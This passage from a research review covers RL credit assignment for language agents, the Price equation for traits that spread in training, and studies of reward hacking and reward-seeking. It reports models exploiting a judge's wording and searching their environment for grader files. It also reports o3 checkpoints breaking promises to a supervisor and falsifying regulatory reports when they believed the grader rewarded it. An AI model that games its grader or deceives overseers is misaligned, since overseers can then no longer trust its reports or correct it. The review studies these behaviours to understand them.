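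credit = C · γᵈ

Here d is the number of steps from the new state to success along the shortest known route, and C is a constant. For ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, Gan set γ to 0.1, so reaching a state one step from success earns a tenth as much as success. An earlier method, GraphGPO, builds the map from the current batch alone. TIGPO adds the links that older versions of the agent found, so an action can get credit for leading towards a route that no attempt in the current batch completed.

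Because a map is useful only if the agent sees the same task again, TIGPO devotes half of each batch to tasks it first tried at least ten updates earlier. It samples four attempts per task and compares their scores with each other and with those of the four attempts from the previous visit.

The old attempts never enter the loss, so the update needs no importance ratios for them, but they can still bias the advantages. Suppose all four old attempts failed with a reward of 0 and all four new ones succeed with a reward of 10. Ordinary GRPO would give the new attempts zero advantage. With the old scores included, the mean is 5 and each new attempt gets an advantage of about 1. This rewards progress, but it also reinforces every unnecessary click in those attempts. This low mean resembles the low baselines that made policies in Chung and colleagues' bandits settle too quickly on whatever they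 had sampled.

The map introduces its own bias because it measures distance along the best route that any version of the agent has found. If the current agent rarely takes that route, an action that leads to it looks more valuable than it is for this agent. In an environment with random outcomes, a link in the map might also come from a single lucky event.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TIGPO succeeded on 91.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.0% for GiGPO and 89.3% for GraphGPO. The difference from GiGPO is within the variation between tests. On WebShop, TIGPO scored 77.5%, GraphGPO 76.4% and GiGPO 73.8%. Gan evaluated the final model with three random seeds, but this measures only the variation between tests, and a second training run might give different results.

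Keeping the map across updates raised the ALFWorld score from 89.3% to 90.7%. Adding the revisits lowered it to 89.6%, probably because groups of four give noisy comparisons. Comparing new scores with old ones then raised it to 91.3%. A training step took about as long as with GraphGPO, so the practical limitation is that tasks must recur exactly and the algorithm must be able to recognise recurring states.

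### Training across several attempts

An agent rewarded for each attempt separately has no reason to gather information that would help only on the next one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed the objective so that early attempts also earn credit for later success. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and can read its earlier attempts and reflections when it tries again.

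Each attempt gets credit for its own reward plus a discounted share of later rewards. With the default discount of 0.6, a failed first attempt gets 0.6 if the second succeeds, or 0.36 if only the third does. A reflection gets credit from the next attempt's reward, so the agent also learns to write useful reflections.

The discount determines how much exploration is worthwhile. Suppose a direct strategy has a 50% chance of success on every attempt and learns nothing from failure. A second strategy uses its first attempt to explore, with a 20% chance of success, and then succeeds 90% of the time on later attempts.

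| Objective | Direct strategy | Looking around first |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Three attempts, discount 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Three attempts, discount 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Training would favour exploration only with the higher discount factor. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a discount factor of 0.9 worked better than 0.6 on MineSweeper, where the player has to uncover hidden information. Intermediate values worked best on WebShop and the box-pushing game Sokoban.

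The next table compares the success rates (%) of LaMer and GiGPO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer succeeded less often than GiGPO on the first attempt but much more often by the third. GiGPO gained little from extra attempts, which is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the agent's trajectories more than LaMer did.

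LaMer lets each new attempt use what the agent learned from the last, so its results within three attempts are not ordinary pass@3 scores. They show that the agent can learn from experience at test time, but they don't settle whether training added solutions that the starting model could never sample. The agent's skill did carry over to two categories of household chores that it had not trained on, where it succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

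Both methods used the same number of trajectories per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another. LaMer also assumes that the agent can start again and will be told whether it failed. A simulated shop can meet both conditions, but a real customer who receives the wrong item may not accept two more attempts.

### Rewarding useful information within an attempt

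Exploration can also help within a single attempt, if the agent knows when to explore. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) first tried telling trained agents to explore on AndroidWorld, a test of operating phone apps. Success fell in eight of the twelve combinations of model size and training method. Agents trained with LaMer did worse at all three sizes, by three to five points.

EAPO has the agent write a plan for what to find out and keep notes on what it has seen. A second trained model estimates how typical those plans and notes are of attempts that succeed from the current situation. The exploration reward is the larger of the estimate for the current notes and γ² times the estimate after adding what the agent sees next.

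Suppose γ is 0.9, the estimate is 0.2 with the current notes, and opening a settings page would raise it to 0.6. The discounted estimate after looking is 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49, so opening the page increases the reward. If the estimate is already 0.6 and the page would raise it only to 0.65, the discounted estimate is 0.53, and the agent does better to continue the task without looking.

The agent also has to be able to return to the previous screen after looking at a new one. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of doing this before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they compared actions only if the agent took them in the same situation and on the same visit number, such as the first or second. Otherwise, an exploratory click on the first visit would be compared with a click on the second, when the agent knows more, and would usually look worse. Without this separation,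 both exploration and task success rose at first and then collapsed.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with EAPO completed 82.1% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 61.8% with DAPO and 61.0% with LaMer. Removing the exploration reward lowered performance substantially, so the reward contributed to the gain. Some of the gain may also come from EAPO's training in how to go back, which the baselines lacked.

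The comparisons on text tasks are harder to trust because the baselines look weak. Hua and colleagues report 42.2% for GiGPO on WebShop and 65.6% for EAPO's largest model. In Gan's experiments, GiGPO reached 73.8% with a much smaller model, and Jiang and colleagues obtained 73.4%. These results leave it unclear how much EAPO would add to a well-tuned system, though they don't show that GiGPO is better, because the set-ups differ.

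EAPO slowed training by about 30% according to one estimate in the paper and by less than 15% according to another. At test time, agents took up to ten more steps per task on average. The agents must also be able to undo what they try, which is possible after opening a menu but not after sending a message.

Another risk is that an agent could raise its reward by learning to write notes that resemble those of successful attempts, without having found out anything useful, because the second model's estimates measure this resemblance.

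## How traits that nobody targeted spread through training

An agent can learn to write convincing notes without having found anything out because the notes earn reward. Other traits spread even though they don't affect the reward. If a shopping agent's successful attempts happen to contain more exclamation marks than its failed ones, an update that makes the successful attempts more likely also makes exclamation marks more common.

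### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a policy update.

Let s be the score of a trait in one output, such as 1 if the output contains an exclamation mark and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level T is the average of s over the policy's outputs. Let ω be the importance ratio for the whole output, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Under the old policy, ω averages 1 if the update gives no probability to outputs that had none before.

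If every output keeps its score, the new level is the old policy's average of ωs, so the change is:

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

If the update also changes the scores themselves by Δs, a second term appears:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. If half of the shopping attempts succeed, and 40% of the successes and 20% of the failures contain an exclamation mark, the trait's level is 0.30. An update that multiplies the probability of each success by 1.2 and of each failure by 0.8 raises the level to 0.32. The covariance equals this increase of 0.02.

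The transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as how flattering an answer is, because the same text is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. An update can change the activations that the same text produces, so the term can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, such as how strongly its activations point in a direction associated with some concept.

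Policy entropy has a transmission term because its score, −log p, changes whenever the policy does. This term equals minus the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. For a small update it is second order, which is why the covariance rule for entropy could leave it out.

The equation holds for any update, so we cannot tell from a positive covariance in the selection term what caused it. The trait may have been correlated with reward, the update may have changed weights that the trait shares with a rewarded action, or the covariance may come from sampling noise.

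### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common by moving probability between outputs. They began with a policy small enough that they could calculate everything exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward.

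Under the same reward function, the trait became more common over 2,000 GRPO updates when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action had could not change in frequency. The Price equation necessarily reproduced the curves because it is an identity.

The test on a language model was harder because the researchers could only estimate the covariance from samples. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options each. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control had no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with three seeds per setting.

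The researchers measured how far the model deferred to hints by asking it 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checking how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, the final effect was near zero, as in the control. The covariances, added up over training, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every setting.

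The threshold makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A hint with the same accuracy is no better than guessing, but one that is right 50% of the time is twice as accurate, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by deferring to it. Deferring may also be hard to unlearn, because once all eight responses to a question copy the same hint, the group no longer gives any signal, even about how to do the sum.

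This also makes the hint experiment a slightly odd example of hitchhiking. Following a good hint causes the model to earn reward, whereas the trait in the small policy only accompanied quality. Following hints is closer to a shortcut that the reward did not exclude.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model while it trained on grade-school mathematics problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which made the transmission term zero. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. Estimated and measured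 changes correlated at 0.98.

These results show that the accounting works on real models with a practical number of samples. They aren't forecasts, because ω is known only after the update. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast needs an extra assumption about how the policy will change.

### Forecasts from the starting policy

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supplies such an assumption. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Before reinforcement learning, Reflection fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then used the resulting checkpoint to predict which behaviours would spread.

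The forecast takes two measurements from a few dozen scored groups at step 0. One is the behaviour's prevalence π, the fraction of attempts that show it. The other is its *selective advantage* g, which is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The log-odds L of the behaviour then change at the rate:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

The constant κη describes how fast the training recipe learns. Reflection fitted it on one completed run and reused it for the others. Behaviours spread when g is positive, become rarer when it is negative, and stay at their starting prevalence when it is near zero.

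Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, but the factor π(1 − π) makes it the slower plain-gradient version from the three-strategy shopping example, so a trait's starting prevalence matters much more. The table gives solutions for an invented recipe with κηg = 0.1.

| Starting prevalence | Batches until the behaviour reaches half of attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 541 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 |

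A behaviour that starts a hundred times rarer takes 76 times as long to reach a frequency of 50%, compared with about three times as long under the replicator equation.

Reflection tested a version of the equation for the reward itself, in which reward rises in proportion to its spread within groups. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone. Squaring these correlations shows that the ceiling accounts for about 21% of the variation in actual gains and the equation for about 62%, which still leaves more than a third unexplained.

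That figure is about reward and doesn't directly measure misbehaviour. Reflection reports that the equation also correctly predicted whether a given reward function would amplify or suppress misbehaviours. It used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed template-heavy answers and unnecessary markdown formatting. Both behaviours are easy for a grader to detect and common enough to measure in a few dozen groups. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in the sample, and then neither π nor g could be estimated.

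The forecast also treats g as fixed, but g can change as the policy changes. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studied models trained against a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. Before each run, the researchers calculated the covariance between a trait, such as the use of headers, and a planned edit to the reward model. After edits that reduced the reward for headers, the response matched the forecast early on, but by step 200 it was two to three times as large as forecast. In a later test with equal reductions and increases in reward, the policy moved further after the reduction in all nine comparisons. A forecast based only on the starting covariance would predict equal movement in both directions.

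### A reward hack has to be sampled first

A **reward hack** earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. For example, a software agent might edit the tests that are supposed to check its code. Such a hack can have a large selective advantage and still never spread if the agent never samples it or anything similar.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves the general version of this. Let p be the share of attempts that contain some event, and let Δ be how much the event raises the chance of success. The event's share among successful attempts exceeds its share among all attempts by:

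p(1 − p) · Δ / (overall success rate)

If a hack appears in 1% of attempts and always succeeds, while other attempts succeed 20% of the time, it makes up 4.8% of the successes. Reinforcing successes therefore makes it more common. If the hack never appears, training can't reinforce it, however much more reward it would earn. Reinforcement also won't make it more common if it earns no more than honest attempts do.

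Small experiments can miss rare hacks that a large run will almost certainly find. A hack with a probability of one in 100,000 per attempt has about a 17% chance of appearing at least once in the 19,200 attempts of Feng and colleagues' shopping runs. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts for Beam. The same hack would appear about 1,000 times in that many attempts if it were available throughout and its probability never changed.

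How strongly training reinforces a hack depends on the rest of the group. The hack's advantage is 2.65 if it is the only success among eight attempts, but only 1 if three honest attempts also succeed. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on tasks that the agent can't yet solve honestly, where the hack may also be the only reason the group provides any training signal. Keeping very hard tasks in the training set, as CANOPY does, makes it more important that the grader can't be fooled on them.

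Reflection describes a reward hack that emerged while it was training Beam to admit ignorance. The first reward had five levels, and scored confident correct answers above hedged correct ones and hedged errors above confident errors. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to three levels (1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong answer) and tightened the judge's instructions.

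In the same project, Reflection set out to make one trait more common before reinforcement learning began. Beam rarely declined to answer at first, so Reflection added demonstrations, two thirds of which were refusals to guess. For reinforcement learning, it then chose questions on which the model gave a mix of responses. Of the test questions that the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. Reflection describes the demonstrations as a necessary first step but reports no run without them, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

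### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Some traits are ways of thinking that could help on many tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how training might favour them in its **behavioural selection model**. The model predicts an AI system's patterns of thought from how likely each pattern was to begin with and how far it leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced. Reflection's forecast uses the same two factors to predict something easier to observe.

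Researchers worry most about **reward-seeking**, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. This differs from reward hacking, which can occur without the model considering the grader, as when it skips difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeker can also do honest work because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures on a trait so that researchers can compare and test arguments that had mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

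A hypothetical calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a fixed amount of practice is split evenly among shops. A local skill, such as knowing where one shop puts its size menu, improves only with practice in that shop. A general strategy improves with practice in that shop too, and a tenth as much with practice in any other.

| Environments | Learning speed of each local skill | Learning speed of the general strategy |
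|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A greater variety of environments slows improvement in both the general strategy and the local skills, but it affects the local skills much more. With 100 environments, the general strategy improves about 11 times as fast as any local skill.

*Physics of RL*, a toy model from March 2026, works out a similar competition in more detail. Each attempt either involves reward-seeking, with probability q, or doesn't. If S is the average reward with it and L the average reward without it, the expected reward is:

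qS + (1 − q)L

Training raises q, the probability that the agent takes the reward-seeking route, when that route's score, S, exceeds the local skill's score, L. Both scores improve with practice, each in proportion to how often the agent takes the corresponding route, and both can eventually become perfect. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a lead that the local skill is too slow to close, or because it starts level and improves faster. If the local skill catches up first, training stops raising q.

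Adding environments speeds up the spread of traits that transfer between them. In the model's main example, reward-seeking starts out rare but is more effective than local skills, and it transfers well while they hardly transfer. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking prevails over local skills. This number is larger when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave the same general result.

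The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve performance when thinking about reward, which the post calls probably unrealistic. It also treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that each attempt either has or lacks. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalises across environments without being reward-seeking. Varied environments should favour all general strategies, including the reasoning skills that developers want, so the case for reward-seeking in particular depends on whether it beats the others.

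Motives other than reward-seeking could also do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are about as plausible, and that they carry different risks from a model that seeks reward on its current task.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished these aims by changing the model's beliefs. It used checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capabilities, without safety training.

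In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of writing Python loops and users who preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the style its documents said the grader preferred, minus how often the second copy uses that same style. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

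In early trials, models treated one authority's preference for a style as a sign that the others probably shared it. Teaching only the grader's preference would therefore not show whether a model was following the grader's preference or another authority's. Giving two authorities opposing preferences removes this ambiguity. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please a grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

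Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so a general increase in responsiveness to authority does not fully explain the shift toward the grader.

A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then reached a point where it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

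| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes similar growth in a test where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

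The early figures need some care because training on either set of documents lowered promise-breaking at the early checkpoint to well below its rate before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect this is because the documents contain so much about honesty. The strength of the trend also varied between coding evaluations. All the checkpoints come from one run that didn't vary the number of environments, so the result is consistent with the prediction about variety but doesn't test it.

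Reading the model's reasoning would have shown much less. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run reasoned explicitly about graders in only 30% and 32% of transcripts. A Price equation based on the text has a similar limitation, because a kept promise looks the same whether the model kept it for the supervisor or for the grader. A score for honesty can therefore rise while the reason for the honesty changes.

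Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be connected. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Redwood Research had already judged that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

### Shaping the starting policy

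If a trait's starting prevalence has so much influence, developers could try to set it before reinforcement learning begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues for this on the grounds that rewards can only reinforce or discourage motives and behaviours that the policy tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also focuses on the properties a model has just before heavy reinforcement learning, and describes a rich-get-richer dynamic during that training.

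The equations partly support this argument. In Reflection's equation, prevalence affects how fast a behaviour spreads, while the sign of g determines whether it spreads. Making a hack ten times rarer therefore delays its spread by roughly a factor of eight to ten, whereas fixing the grader reverses the spread. The delay can become permanent if honest strategies reach full reward while the hack is still rare, because the hack's advantage then falls to zero. On tasks that the agent never learns to do honestly, the hack keeps its advantage and eventually spreads.

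The selection that spreads unwanted traits can evidently spread good ones too, although the experimental evidence comes from shaping the rewards during reinforcement learning, not the starting policy. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness to an otherwise normal run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks of traits such as honesty, flattery and reward hacking. Later fine-tuning on harmful data eroded the trained traits less easily. Training on health conversations alone also reduced problems in other areas.

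*How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that strong training does more than select among behaviours a model already has. Its evidence is that under enough pressure a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful, which would be surprising if training only picked the best of several human-like characters. If training can build new strategies step by step, a developer can't make them all rare in advance. Reflection similarly found that although the checkpoint before reinforcement learning predicts behaviours relevant to alignment, their prevalence can change dramatically afterwards.

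It is also unclear how anyone would know that the shaping had worked. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who trained for honesty and then tested for it might see a similar result from a model that had only learned what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier evidence, which they describe as preliminary, that alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

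In principle, a policy that can influence its own exploration could also influence its own updates, and so contribute to the spread of traits that nobody targeted.

### Which results come from large models

Soubki and colleagues tracked traits in detail in models with at most 2 billion parameters. The equation holds at any size, but which traits correlate with reward will differ. A model that can already do the arithmetic has little to gain from copying a hint that is right half the time, but copying could still increase its reward on problems beyond its ability.

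The evidence from the large models Beam and o3 is narrower. Reflection's forecasts of misbehaviour worked for formatting habits. In a biology evaluation, the finished Beam model also searched its working environment for files that might contain graders or expected answers, and found none. Since that observation covers only the finished model, it can't show whether reinforcement learning introduced the habit. The o3 checkpoints show a change during training, but they come from a single run.

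Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on its own models. In Claude Fable 5, internal representations that distinguish environments by how easy they are to exploit became more distinct over training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had some causal role. This is evidence that large models track their graders, but it doesn't show whether they would act on what the grader rewards when that conflicts with what someone else wants.

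Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning and as models understand their own situation better, extrapolating from a trend within one run. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test with small models: create environments in which reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, fine-tune the models to do more of this reasoning at the start, and then train them on one environment or on many. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should be able to become dominant from a lower starting prevalence when there are more environments.
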